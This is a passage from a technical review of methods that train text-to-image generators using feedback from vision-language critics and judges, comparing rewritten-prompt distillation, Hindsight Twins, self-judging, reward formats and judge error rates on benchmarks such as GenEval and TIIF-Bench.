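Suppose a prompt asks for two red cups and the image shows three. The critic notes the error, and a language model writes a new prompt that stresses exactly two cups. Training then uses two copies of the generator. The student sees the original prompt c, and the teacher sees the rewritten prompt r. Both receive the same noisy latent z, taken from the student's own sampling, and each predicts a velocity. Apart from a weight for each sampling step, training minimises the average of

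‖v_student(z, c) − v_teacher(z, r)‖²

The student can't see the rewritten prompt, so it can match the teacher only by learning to respond to "two red cups" as the teacher responds to the longer description. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. Of the 20 sampling steps, Wu and colleagues use only the six noisiest, which largely determine the layout. No gradient passes through the critic, so it can be a commercial model that only returns text.

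In a stricter version, the generator also makes an image from the rewritten prompt, and the rewrite enters training only if the critic accepts that image. On GenEval-style prompts, 2,664 attempts yielded 800 usable rewrites. Collecting them took 100 of the run's 105 GPU-hours.

The results for Qwen-Image-2512, with one image per prompt and no critique at test time, were:

| Critic used in training | GenEval | GenEval 2 |
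|---|---|---|
| None | 0.747 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.808 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with checked rewrites | 0.818 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.882 | 35.5 |

The gains on GenEval are substantial, but on the harder GenEval 2 they are small or absent. The runs differed in settings such as the learning rate, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the critic or the checks.

In a second experiment, training with critiques raised the GenEval 2 score of the newer Qwen-Image-2.1 from 13.3 to 40.4, averaged over three runs. As a control, Wu and colleagues trained another copy on prompts that a language model had rewritten without seeing any image. Its score rose from 13.5 to 32.4, while the matching run with critiques reached 39.4. The control therefore achieved nearly three quarters of the gain without any judgement of the generator's output. Qwen-Image-2.1 probably depends heavily on detailed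 prompts, which would also explain why it started so far below its predecessor.

Training gave the generator only part of the improvement that a critique gives at test time. On GenEval 2, one critique and a new image raised the untrained Qwen-Image-2512's score from 31.9 to 42.5. After training with checked rewrites, the generator scored 35.1 without a critique and 46.2 with one. On the easier GenEval, training gave most of the improvement, with a score of 0.818 compared with 0.826 for the untrained generator with a critique.

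The critic's feedback also had side effects. Scores fell by 1 to 4 points out of 100 on prompts that the generator had already handled well, and many images acquired muted colours and plain backgrounds. Wu and colleagues trace this style to their own instructions asking for realism.

### Why the rewrite outweighs the fix

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* explains both the weak gains on GenEval 2 and the unwanted style. If a user asks for "four brown monkeys" and gets three, the obvious correction is to ask for four, which the user has already done. In all 1,341 errors examined, the critic's proposed fix was identical to the user's phrase. Putting it into the prompt would change nothing, so the teacher's and student's outputs would not differ.

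The critic therefore has to write a longer prompt. The median length rose from 10 words to between 22 and 25, and 59 to 74% of the revisions added a setting or lighting that the user hadn't mentioned. For example, a revision might put the monkeys on a mossy log at sunset.

Four prompts help to separate the correction from these additions:

| Prompt | Wording | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| c | User's | Four |
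| h | User's | Three |
| r | Critic's | Four |
| r′ | Critic's | Three |

Let v(p) be the velocity that the teacher predicts under prompt p for the same noisy image. As a simplification, suppose that changing "three" to "four" always adds F to the velocity, and that changing the user's wording to the critic's always adds W. Then

v(c) = v(h) + F

v(r) = v(h) + F + W

Training the student to match a teacher that sees the rewritten prompt r moves the student's prediction from v(c) to v(r), a change of W = v(r) − v(c). Both prompts ask for four monkeys, so the correction to the number of monkeys cancels out of W, and the student learns only the mossy log and the sunset.

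Real effects don't add up so neatly. The exact decomposition is

v(r) − v(c) = [v(r) − v(r′)] − [v(c) − v(h)] + [v(r′) − v(h)]

The first bracket is the fix in the critic's wording, and the second is the fix in the user's. They have opposite signs, so they cancel to the extent that they agree. The third bracket compares two descriptions of the same faulty image and contains only the rewrite.

Measurements support this account, but more strongly for some generators than others. At high noise levels, only 5.7% of the update's squared length lay in the direction of the fix for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and 3 to 4% for Qwen-Image-2512. The two versions of the fix pointed in similar directions for Stable Diffusion, with a cosine of about 0.7 at the highest noise levels, where 1 means the same direction. For Qwen-Image, the cosine never exceeded 0.35, so the cancellation is far from complete.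 For FLUX.2-klein, the rewrite dominated only when the image was almost pure noise.

### Training on the difference between two prompts

If the problem is that r and c differ mainly in style, the remedy is to compare two prompts that differ only in the error. The critic writes its revision as a template with a slot, such as "a family of ___ brown monkeys on a mossy log". Filling the slot with the fix gives r, and filling it with what the image actually shows gives r′. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* calls this method Hindsight Twins. For a failed image, the student's target is

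v* = v(c) + 2λσ [v(r) − v(r′)]

where σ is the noise level, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The log and the sunset appear in both prompts, so their effects largely cancel. The factor 2σ puts more weight on the noisy steps that determine the layout. For an image that the critic accepts, the target is just v(c), which keeps the student close to the teacher.

Even with a shared template, changing one word in a prompt also changes the numbers that the generator's text encoder produces for the words around it. The method therefore copies the numbers for the shared words from r to r′. Without this step, some of the critic's scenery reappeared in the images.

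The next table compares several training signals on GenEval 2. The generators were trained on half of the benchmark's 800 prompts and tested on the other half, with Qwen3-VL-32B as critic. The second column shows what remains in the simplified example.

| Training signal | What remains | Qwen-Image-2512 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.2-klein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.9 | 19.6 | 23.5 |
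| Score only | | 33.3 | 19.8 | 23.0 |
| v(r) − v(c), as in UniEvo-VL | W | 33.5 | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| v(r) − v(h) | F + W | 40.9 | 29.1 | 27.3 |
| v(c) − v(h) | F | 43.2 | 24.8 | 10.4 |
| v(r) − v(r′), Hindsight Twins | F | 45.3 | 30.7 | 25.4 |

The results mostly fit the simplified example. Methods that leave only the rewrite barely help, while those that keep the fix usually help. But a short prompt in the user's own words worked poorly as the basis for the comparison on two of the generators, and FLUX.2-klein collapsed with it. The critic's longer description seems to give the generator a more stable context, even though training cancels most of its content. The best method also differed for FLUX.2-klein, where mixing the user's and the critic's wording scored highest, but by less than the variation between runs.

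The comparison with UniEvo-VL's approach needs some care because *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* re-implemented it and reached only 0.748 on GenEval after training on that benchmark's prompts, whereas Wu and colleagues reported 0.808 for the original. On GenEval 2, both papers report that unchecked rewrites from a Qwen critic add almost nothing.

The evaluator in the table belongs to the same model family as the critic. Measured with the second evaluator, InternVL3.5-38B, the gains were 8.8, 12.5 and 3.0 points. With GenEval's object detector, on prompts not used in training, they were 3.4, 6.8 and 1.1 points. The evidence for an improvement is therefore solid, but the size of the improvement is less certain because no people labelled the images.

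The gains also varied by skill. For Qwen-Image, accuracy rose from 75% to 90% on attributes and from 67% to 75% on counts, but stayed at about 61% on positions. This may be because the target formula strengthens the generator's own response to differences in the prompt, such as "three" versus "four", and the generator may respond only weakly to the difference between "left of" and "right of". Reinforcement learning improved positions more than any other skill in Bhatnagar's study, and editing also helped most with spatial prompts, so the form of the feedback seems to affect which skills improve.

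Written feedback worked clearly better than scores in this setting. The "score only" row uses DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method, with the same critic and one image per prompt. This puts DiffusionNFT at a disadvantage, because it normally compares several images for the same prompt. But in a separate experiment on all 800 prompts, Hindsight Twins reached 48.8 in 100 minutes with one image per prompt, while DiffusionNFT reached 37.8 in 362 minutes with four.

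These results don't show that the trained generator can draw anything that repeated sampling from the untrained one would miss. In Wang and Ying's study, an untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 33.7 when a perfect picker chose the best of four images, while the trained version here scored 30.7 with one image. The two studies used different settings, but training seems to have helped roughly as much as picking the best of three or four images.

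Feedback in words can change the prompt, whereas the sampling view takes the probabilities p(x | c) under the original prompt as given. An image that is rare under "four brown monkeys" may be common under a fuller description, and training can teach the generator to produce such images more often from the short prompt. The limit then depends on what the generator can draw from the most helpful description.

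### Twelve rounds, and a critic that likes sunsets

Hindsight Twins replaces the teacher with the current student at the start of each round, so improvements can accumulate across rounds, as can any unwanted style. The table compares Hindsight Twins with the mixed pair, v(r) − v(h), over a longer run.

| Generator | Method | Round 6 | Round 9 | Round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Mixed pair | 46.8 | 48.6 | 44.3 |
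| | Hindsight Twins | 53.0 | 55.3 | 56.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Mixed pair | 29.1 | 30.0 | 29.3 |
| | Hindsight Twins | 30.7 | 31.4 | 29.7 |
| FLUX.2-klein | Mixed pair | 27.3 | 30.5 | 29.3 |
| | Hindsight Twins | 25.4 | 30.6 | 31.4 |

Hindsight Twins kept improving on two generators but got slightly worse on Stable Diffusion, where it ended almost level with the mixed pair. The large lead on Qwen-Image comes from runs that trained on the test prompts, although without any reference images or labels. After four rounds of training on separate prompts, the lead was 4.6 points. It is unknown whether the larger lead would appear on new prompts after twelve rounds.

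*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* tested how far a critic's habits can spread by telling the critic to put warm sunset light into every revision. This hardly affected its diagnosis of errors, as its pass/fail decisions matched the ordinary critic's about 99% of the time. Before training, 1.4 to 2.7% of images showed a sunset. After training on the full rewrite or the mixed pair, 82.1 to 99.6% did, depending on the generator. With Hindsight Twins, the figure was 1.2 to 2.4%.

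The habit could also damage prompt-following. With the sunset critic, the mixed pair lowered Stable Diffusion's score from 19.6 to 16.0, while Hindsight Twins raised it to 30.2. With a vintage-film critic, the mixed pair gave 99.9% of images the vintage look, and the score fell to 11.4 as the requested objects shrank or disappeared into grainy meadows.

Telling the critic to write less didn't solve the problem. Even under rules that forbade unnecessary detail, the sunset critic's habit still appeared in 76% of the images from a student trained on the full rewrite. Shorter revisions also lowered Hindsight Twins' score on Stable Diffusion from 30.9 to 27.2, and the score fell to 24.8 when the critic could only add words of emphasis.

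Hindsight Twins stopped the critic's scenery from spreading, but it also changed the generator's style. With the ordinary critic, the share of Stable Diffusion images with a plain background rose from 62% to 76% after six rounds and to 83% after nine. The earlier methods had lowered it to about 50%.

Random errors in the critiques did much less harm than persistent ones. When a quarter of the critiques came from unrelated prompts, the score on Stable Diffusion fell only from 30.9 to 30.4. With half of them swapped, it fell to 28.4, still far above the untrained model's 19.6. This is probably because unrelated critiques push the generator in different directions and partly cancel out. The experiment doesn't cover a critic that makes the same mistake every time, such as miscounting monkeys in the same way.

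### Gradients and words compared

| | Gradients | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on one image | About 3.1 million numbers at 1024 × 1024 pixels | Usually a few dozen words |
| Access to the judge | Its weights, in memory alongside the generator | Only its text output |
| Main cost | Memory, and computation through judge and generator | Time spent writing critiques and making new images |
| What can slip through | Textures or styles that raise the judge's score | Scenery, lighting and style from the critic's wording |
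| Typical failures | No smooth path to a correct picture; collapse in long runs | A wrong diagnosis; an editor or generator that can't act on it |

The difference in the first row is smaller than it looks, because the teacher turns the words into a velocity for every value in the latent during training, so the student receives a dense signal either way. With gradients, the detail in that signal comes from the judge's response to small changes in pixels, which may make no visual sense, whereas with words it comes from what the generator has learned about language. Words are safer in one respect, because they move the generator towards images that it would make from some ordinary prompt. But the generator may be unable to draw a layout even when the critic explains it perfectly.

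Words are also easier to inspect than numbers. A developer can search a batch of critiques for "sunset" before training on them, but can't tell from a list of three million numbers which style it will produce. However, inspection only works if the developer knows what to look for, and each of the ordinary critic's additions looked harmless on its own.

The methods are hard to rank by how much computation they need because the published runs differ so much. *Diffusion-DRF* took 158 GPU-hours to train a video generator. Hindsight Twins took between 19 and 100 minutes for its main runs on images, most of it spent generating and criticising the images.

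None of the studies discussed here compares gradients with words using the same generator, judge, prompts and budget. *Diffusion-DRF* compares gradients with scores, and *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* compares words with scores, but the results don't carry over from video to images. The closest is an experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which GPT-4o's expanded prompts helped more than the gradient did. But GPT-4o wrote those prompts without seeing any image, and it is much more capable than the model that supplied the gradients, so the result may reflect the difference between the models more than that between words and gradients.

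## Judging with the generator's own understanding or with a larger model

A unified model can use its own understanding branch as the judge, so a developer doesn't have to run a second VLM. This also helps to test the three views, because any improvement from the model's own judgments can't come from a more capable model's knowledge. However, a model that can't draw two cats may also be unable to count them.

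### Scores for each part of a picture

SRUM, Jin and colleagues' method, gets written scores from the understanding branch. The unified model BAGEL first makes about 6,000 images from the training prompts of T2I-CompBench. SAM, a model that outlines objects, then proposes boxes in each image. For every box, the understanding branch names the object and rates it from −1 to 1 for relevance and visual quality. It also rates the layout of the whole image, and SRUM rescales this rating to between 0 and 1. For the prompt "a microwave hidden by a horse", one image got 1.00 for layout, 0.95 for the boxes with the horse, 0.50 for the microwave and 0 for the floor.

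Training then uses these scores as weights. Let α be the layout score, R the score of a region, v the velocity that the generator predicts, and v_img the velocity that leads back to the image it made before. Training minimises roughly the average of

(αR + 0.5) · (v − v_img)²

over all regions. In the example, the weight is 1.45 for the horse and 0.5 for the floor, so the generator learns to reproduce the horse more strongly. A region with a score of −0.9 would get a weight of −0.4, which pushes the generator away from what it drew there. The constant 0.5 keeps the generator close to its earlier images overall.

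BAGEL can reason in text before it draws. With reasoning on both before and after training, its T2I-CompBench score rose from 84.46 to 88.37. The paper's summary reports a rise from 82.18 to 88.37, but 82.18 is the untrained model's score without reasoning. The evaluator was also a VLM, from the Qwen2.5-VL family, and its scores may be too high. The gain on prompts about positions was 7.2 points with this evaluator but 2.2 with an older specialised one. On GenEval, the score for positions stayed at 0.64, and the average over the six categories rose only from 0.847 to 0.853.

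Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned BAGEL on the same images without any scores. On T2I-ReasonBench, whose prompts include idioms and scientific facts, this control raised the result from 43.82 to 45.37, and SRUM raised it to 46.75. More than half of SRUM's gain therefore came from retraining on the model's own images rather than from the scores its understanding branch gave them.

### Reading the prompt back from the image

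Prompt likelihood avoids written scores altogether. The VLM receives the image, followed by the prompt that the generator started from, and the software records how probable the VLM finds each token of the prompt. For a prompt c with n tokens and an image x, the reward is the mean log-probability:

R(x, c) = (1/n) Σ_t log p(c_t | c_1, …, c_(t−1), x)

The VLM doesn't write anything, so the reward takes a single pass and involves no random draws.

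Some prompts are more probable than others whatever the image shows, simply because their wording is more common. This language prior looks like a source of error, but it cancels when training compares images for the same prompt. The reward for image x_i splits into two parts:

R(x_i, c) = (1/n) log p(c) + (1/n) log [p(c | x_i) / p(c)] = b + d_i

The prior b is the same for every image in the group, so it drops out of the group-relative advantage like any other constant.

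Suppose the mean log-probability of "two cats left of a red chair" is −2.5 without an image, −1.4 with a correct image and −1.7 with a picture of three cats. Subtracting the prior of −2.5 gives rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 for the two images, but the difference is still 0.3.

In a test by Huang and colleagues, a picture of five cats mainly lowered the probability of the word "Two" in a prompt for two cats. A picture of a chair instead of a guitar lowered the probability of "guitar". Each result comes from only four pairs of images. An error in one word also counts for less in a long prompt, where other differences between the images may hide it. Adjusting the reward for each token separately didn't reliably help.

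GvU, the method of Pan and colleagues, uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which equals e^R. The prior then becomes a common factor e^b, and dividing by the standard deviation removes it. They call this a token-level reward, but each image receives one number. Training the unified model X-Omni on 50,000 prompts, with its own understanding branch as judge, raised its GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.81 and its score on GenEval++, which has more objects per prompt, from 0.282 to 0.404.

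To check that the reward responds to details, Pan and colleagues removed the words for counts, colours and positions from the prompts, and the reward fell. This test is weaker evidence than the one with five cats because it changes the text and keeps the image. The language prior therefore no longer cancels and could explain part of the fall.

*Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea in both directions, with a method called SUDER. SUDER scores an image by the likelihood of its prompt, and a caption by the likelihood of the image it describes. The second score is possible because the model, Janus-Pro-7B, generates an image as a sequence of tokens and so assigns it a probability. The model produces eight outputs for each input and is trained to prefer the one with the highest reward over the one with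 the lowest.

This raised the GenEval score from 0.79 to 0.84, mostly because the counting score rose from 0.57 to 0.70. Rewarding captions as well as images improved the model's understanding but made little difference to its images. On T2I-CompBench, the colour score rose from 0.643 to 0.782 when training rewarded only images and to 0.777 when it rewarded both. It fell to 0.531 when training rewarded only captions.

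### Pairs of images that the model makes itself

An earlier method, *SILMM* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2024), shows more directly that a model's own verdicts can help train it. A unified model writes 16,000 prompts, draws 30 images for each, and splits every prompt into yes/no questions. Each image's score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over the questions. The model then learns from pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring images.

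Qu and colleagues trained the model DreamLLM on this score and, for comparison, on random scores. Its T2I-CompBench result for attributes was 22.94 before training, 23.41 after training on random scores and 34.85 after training on its own scores, so nearly all of the improvement came from the judgements. Training on only the share of questions answered "yes" gave 25.36, so much of the improvement depended on including the model's degree of confidence.

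For another model, SEED-LLaMA, the attribute score rose from 19.2 to 39.6, but the layout score rose only from 20.3 to 25.1. Qu and colleagues suggest that the generator rarely drew an image with a good enough layout to serve as the preferred one, and that the judge also had trouble understanding layouts. Further rounds of training brought smaller and smaller gains.

Choosing the best and worst of many images also creates bad pairs. If all the images are correct, or all are wrong in the same way, the model still has to prefer one of them. *OSPO* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found many such pairs when running SILMM's procedure on Janus-Pro-7B, and instead makes the worse image on purpose. The model changes the prompt, for example by swapping the colours of two objects, and adds the same background details to both versions. It then generates one image from each. It keeps a pair only if its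 own yes/no answers give the better image a high score and show at least one fault in the worse one.

OSPO raised the attribute score of Janus-Pro-7B on a newer version of T2I-CompBench from 0.418 to 0.756. Most of this gain didn't depend on the model judging images. The score still reached 0.716 without the filtering and selection, because it was already known which image came from the wrong prompt. On GenEval, the gain was smaller, from 0.796 to 0.831, and about half of it remained without those steps. The Hindsight Twins method similarly trains on the difference between two versions of a critic's prompt.

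### Is understanding ahead of drawing?

These methods assume that a unified model understands images better than it draws them. The evidence is weaker than the papers' confident wording suggests. Jin and colleagues show an example in which BAGEL draws several wrong images and its understanding branch identifies the errors. Hong and colleagues found that understanding stopped improving early in training while generation kept improving, and infer that understanding was already strong. But understanding may instead have stopped improving because the reward for captions was less informative.

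Pan and colleagues compared two versions of X-Omni with similar understanding scores, 50.7 and 49.8 on MMT-Bench. The first was much worse at generating images, with a GenEval score of 0.21 compared with 0.68, but it gained more from training on its own rewards, about 0.29 compared with 0.13. This fits the idea that the gap between understanding and generation drives the improvement, although a weak generator also has more easy mistakes to correct.

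None of this measures understanding and drawing on a common scale, which may not be possible. But a training loop only needs a judge that ranks images for the same prompt better than chance. The comparison with random scores shows that even DreamLLM, a model from 2023, could do that for attributes.

### Nine judges for one generator

Huang and colleagues tested whether a larger judge would do better by training BAGEL nine times with prompt likelihood as the reward. Eight runs used an outside VLM as the judge, and one used BAGEL's own understanding branch. They call the reward SpectraReward when the judge is an outside model and Self-SpectraReward when it is the generator's own branch. The table shows the resulting scores on GenEval and on the short and long prompts of TIIF-Bench.

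| Judge | GenEval | TIIF short | TIIF long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Gemma3-4B | 83.6 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 87.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| Gemma3-12B, pretrained only | 88.7 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 84.5 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 84.9 | 78.5 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
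| BAGEL's own branch | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

BAGEL's own understanding branch, which has about seven billion parameters, was the best judge on GenEval and close to the best on TIIF-Bench. The largest judge did worse than the two smaller ones in its family. A judge's family mattered at least as much as its size, since both InternVL judges barely improved the GenEval score.

The differences at the top are small. On GenEval, BAGEL's own understanding branch leads the 30B judge by 1.2 points, or about seven prompts, and the pretrained Gemma model by only 0.8 points. Huang and colleagues report one score per judge, with no margin of error. The table therefore gives more support to the claim that BAGEL can match much larger judges than to the claim that it beats them.

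The judges' sizes also differ less than they appear to. Qwen3-VL-30B uses only about three billion of its parameters for each token, and the 235B version uses about 22 billion. The 8B judge uses all of its parameters for every token, so by this measure it is larger than the 30B judge.

OmniGen2, a second unified model, gave a similar result. Its understanding branch is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose VLM. With this branch as judge, OmniGen2's GenEval score rose from 81.2 to 89.1, compared with 87.7 when the outside model Qwen3-VL-30B was the judge. Its score on long TIIF prompts rose from 77.4 to 81.3, but only to 77.9 with the outside judge. Scores on short TIIF prompts and on DPG-Bench, a benchmark of long, detailed prompts, were slightly higher with the outside judge.

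In SRUM, which uses written scores, the choice of judge made even less difference. BAGEL reached 88.37 on T2I-CompBench with its own scores, 88.01 with those of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 87.52 with those of a 7-billion-parameter one. The evaluator was also a Qwen model, which if anything should have raised the results obtained with the outside judges.

### The format of the score matters more

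Huang and colleagues also kept BAGEL as its own judge and changed only the form of the reward.

| Reward | GenEval | TIIF short | TIIF long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Written score from 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| Probability of "yes" to one question | 83.1 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| Prompt likelihood | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

The GenEval results span 11.8 points across the formats, twice the 5.9 points across the nine judges. All the rewards in this table come from the same model, so the results depend on how well the score reflects the judge's assessment as well as on the judge's ability to recognise a correct image.

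In *PromptEcho*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found the same with an outside judge, Qwen3-VL-32B. They trained the generator Z-Image on either the likelihood the judge assigned to the prompt or the scores the judge wrote. Training on prompt likelihood raised GenEval from 0.75 to 0.82, while training on written scores raised it only to 0.76 and lowered the result on short TIIF prompts. They explain that the judge often gave every image for a prompt the same written score, so the generator had nothing to learn from.

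Ties alone would only slow training, but written scores made BAGEL worse. The group-relative formula may explain why. If fifteen of sixteen images get a 5 and one gets a 4, the standard deviation is only 0.24, so the lower-scored image gets an advantage of −3.9. If the 4 was a mistake, training strongly discourages an image that is as good as the others.

The probability of "yes" did poorly as a reward when it came from a single question about the whole prompt. Asking a separate question about each part of the prompt worked much better. With such a reward, DVReward, and the same training algorithm, BAGEL scored 88.0 on GenEval, not far below the 89.5 it reached with prompt likelihood. The algorithm made a larger difference. BAGEL scored only 85.3 when Huang and colleagues trained it with Flow-GRPO, using the same prompt-likelihood reward from its own branch.

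### A case where the larger judge did better

PromptEcho seems to contradict the finding that larger judges don't always help. Liu and colleagues trained Z-Image with two judges of different sizes, keeping all other settings the same. The second column of the table shows how many percentage points more often Gemini preferred the trained generator's image than the untrained one's on 2,000 long captions.

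| Judge | Preference on long captions | GenEval | DPG-Bench | TIIF short | TIIF long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 0.75 | 86.90 | 84.91 | 83.16 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +18.3 | 0.77 | 87.15 | 89.08 | 87.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +26.8 | 0.82 | 87.92 | 88.50 | 88.94 |

The larger judge did better on everything except the short TIIF prompts. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger VLMs give better rewards.

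But the larger judge had an advantage besides its size, because it had also written the training prompts. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-32B describe about 100,000 images in detail, then used these captions, typically 200 to 400 words long, as prompts. They argue that the same model should write the captions and judge the images, because every VLM describes images in its own way. By that argument, the 8B judge was at a disadvantage because it scored images against another model's descriptions. The long test captions came from the same source, so the second column probably favors the larger judge the most. GenEval's short prompts did not come from that source, and the larger judge still led by five points on them.

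The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found better results with a judge of about 30 billion parameters than with the 8B judge, though for BAGEL the difference was only half a point on GenEval. Huang and colleagues saw the decline with a judge of 235 billion parameters, a size that Liu and colleagues didn't test. Liu and colleagues also didn't test a generator's own branch as the judge. In video training, judges of up to seven billion parameters kept improving the generator, but those results don't cover judges anywhere near 235 billion either. Caption length may matter too, since a 300-word caption contains many small details that a smaller judge could miss.

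### Why a model might be a good judge of its own images

Huang and colleagues attribute BAGEL's success as its own judge to what they call reward-policy alignment. BAGEL's understanding and generation branches share a vision encoder, a vocabulary and training data, so the understanding branch should be well suited to judging the kind of images that the generation branch makes. Jin and colleagues offer some direct support for this in *SRUM*. On the same saved images, BAGEL's scores correlated at 0.58 with the final evaluator's, compared with 0.43 for an outside judge's.

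Other explanations fit the results about as well. BAGEL's understanding branch may be good at predicting captions, whichever generator made the image. Prompt likelihood depends on this skill, and further training to follow instructions may weaken it. Gemma3-12B was a better judge before such training, by 1.2 points on GenEval. The largest Qwen model may be better at reasoning but no better at predicting captions, which is how Huang and colleagues explain its decline.

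BAGEL's branch also had extra information, because it can receive an image through two encoders, one made for understanding and one for generation, while an outside judge has only its own encoder. Without the generation encoder's input, the GenEval score with BAGEL as judge fell from 89.5 to 87.8, slightly below the 88.3 with Qwen3-VL-30B. The drop could count as evidence that matching the judge to the generator helps, or it could mean that the second encoder preserves details that would help any judge.

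OmniGen2 narrows down what the match between generator and judge could consist of. Its understanding branch is a VLM that was also released on its own, so it probably gained little of its skill from joint training with the generator. A close match may not be necessary, because in SUDER, Hong and colleagues got better results from two separately trained copies of Janus-Pro, one generating images and one judging them, than from a single model that did both.

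Swapping the judges could separate these explanations, with BAGEL's branch scoring OmniGen2's images and OmniGen2's branch scoring BAGEL's. If the match between judge and generator matters, each generator should improve most with its own branch as the judge, whereas both should improve most with BAGEL's branch if it is just a good judge.

Self-judging may also have drawbacks that the benchmarks don't measure. Suppose that many captions in a model's training data call any small brown bird a sparrow. The generation branch might then draw a sparrow when the prompt asks for a wren, and the understanding branch might accept the image as a wren, so training would never correct the mistake. GenEval wouldn't reveal it, because its prompts include only common objects. An outside judge trained on different data could make the same mistake but would be less likely to.

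There is no sign of such shared blind spots on the skills that GenEval does measure. BAGEL's score for positions rose from 71.0 to 81.5 with its own branch as judge and to 79.8 with Qwen3-VL-30B. Its counting score rose from 74.1 to 84.4 and 83.1, respectively. Training with its own branch also gave the higher score on GenEval 2, 33.9 against 31.8, even though that benchmark's official evaluator belongs to the Qwen3-VL family. However, these comparisons rely on automatic evaluators. People would need to compare images from the two trained generators, preferably on unusual subjects, to find errors that both branches share.

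Some omissions come from the reward rather than the choice of judge. Prompt likelihood covers only what the prompt mentions. Huang and colleagues give the example of "hot coffee", which implies steam. An image without steam may make those words just as probable, so the reward may not favor steam even if the judge model associates it with hot coffee.

### Does the judge set the ceiling?

Huang and colleagues claim that the reward model determines the ceiling on improvement. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't predict the final scores in their own training runs. When BAGEL judged its own images, its final GenEval score ranged from 77.7 to 89.5 depending on the format of the judge's score, and the choice of algorithm also changed it by several points. BAGEL improved less with the 235B judge than with the 8B one, even though the larger model can presumably recognise more.

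The generator mattered as well. With Qwen3-VL-30B as judge, BAGEL's score on GenEval 2 rose from 23.6 to 31.8. Z-Image and Qwen-Image started only somewhat higher, at 30.6 and 32.4, but reached 49.7 and 60.1 with the same kind of reward. Huang and colleagues used a different training algorithm for these two, so the generators may not account for the whole difference. But the two versions of X-Omni, which had equally capable judges, also show that the generator matters. After training, the weaker version's GenEval score was only about 0.50, below the other version's 0.68 before training.

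BAGEL doesn't seem to have reached the limit of what it can draw, either. In Wang and Ying's study, the untrained model scored 71.7 on GenEval 2 when a perfect picker chose the best of 64 images. In the other study, training with BAGEL's own understanding branch as judge raised the score for single images only to 33.9. The settings differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that BAGEL can already make many good images that it still doesn't produce often after training.

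In practice, improvement in these generators seems to be limited by how well the reward separates the images they make, which fits the sampling view. A larger judge helps if a smaller one can't distinguish those images, which may be why Gemma3-4B didn't improve BAGEL's GenEval score.

A developer could therefore choose a judge by how well its rankings match human labels instead of by its size. People would label a few hundred of the generator's images, in groups that share a prompt, and each candidate judge would rank every group in each scoring format. This would cost much less than nine training runs. But a test on a fixed set of images gives little evidence of how well a judge will rank the images the generator produces later in training.

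## Judge errors that the generator learns to exploit

Random judge errors mostly slow the loop down, as the filtering example showed. Errors that favour a particular kind of wrong image do more damage, because selection and training both make that kind of image more common.

### How often judges are wrong

Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, collected 1,000 pairs of generated images and had three professional annotators say which image in each pair was better. They left out pairs on which nearly all of nine VLM judges agreed, and pairs on which the annotators were divided. The strongest judge, Gemini 3 Pro, chose the same image as the annotators 74.4% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B agreed with them 64.1% of the time and GPT-4o 60.3%. Guessing would give about 50%.

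These figures exclude easy pairs, so they understate how well judges do on ordinary ones. But judging is harder in a loop in another way, because best-of-N and group-relative training compare images from a single generator. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from two different generators and 70.4% of pairs from the same one. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%.

Judges also seem to repeat most of these errors nearly every time they see the same pair. Hu and colleagues asked judges for nine verdicts on each pair and took the majority. Across four kinds of task, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy only from 71.3% to 72.5%, and it didn't help the Qwen3-VL models. If each verdict had an independent 28.7% chance of being wrong, the majority of nine would be right 92% of the time.

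### Kinds of error and what they do to a loop

| Judge error | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Answers "yes" too readily | Wrong images pass the filter, or images tie and training gets no signal |
| Misjudges counts and positions | Slower learning if the errors vary, a lasting fault if they recur |
| Overlooks artefacts or malformed text | Damage builds up because it costs the generator nothing |
| Prefers a style | The style spreads, whether or not the prompt asks for it |
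| Prefers the image in a certain place in the order | Noise if the order varies, a fixed advantage for one image if it doesn't |

The evidence that VLMs have a general tendency to answer "yes" is weaker than commonly assumed. Kamath and colleagues compared a VLM's scores on the separate parts of each prompt with human labels for eight generators. The VLM was too generous to the oldest generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, scoring it 40.8 when people judged 33.7% of the parts correct. It was slightly too strict with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, scoring it 82.8 against 84.4% from people. Leniency does the most harm when a judge is more lenient with some images than others, and Bhatnagar's VLM evaluator was especially lenient with wrong images that another VLM had picked.

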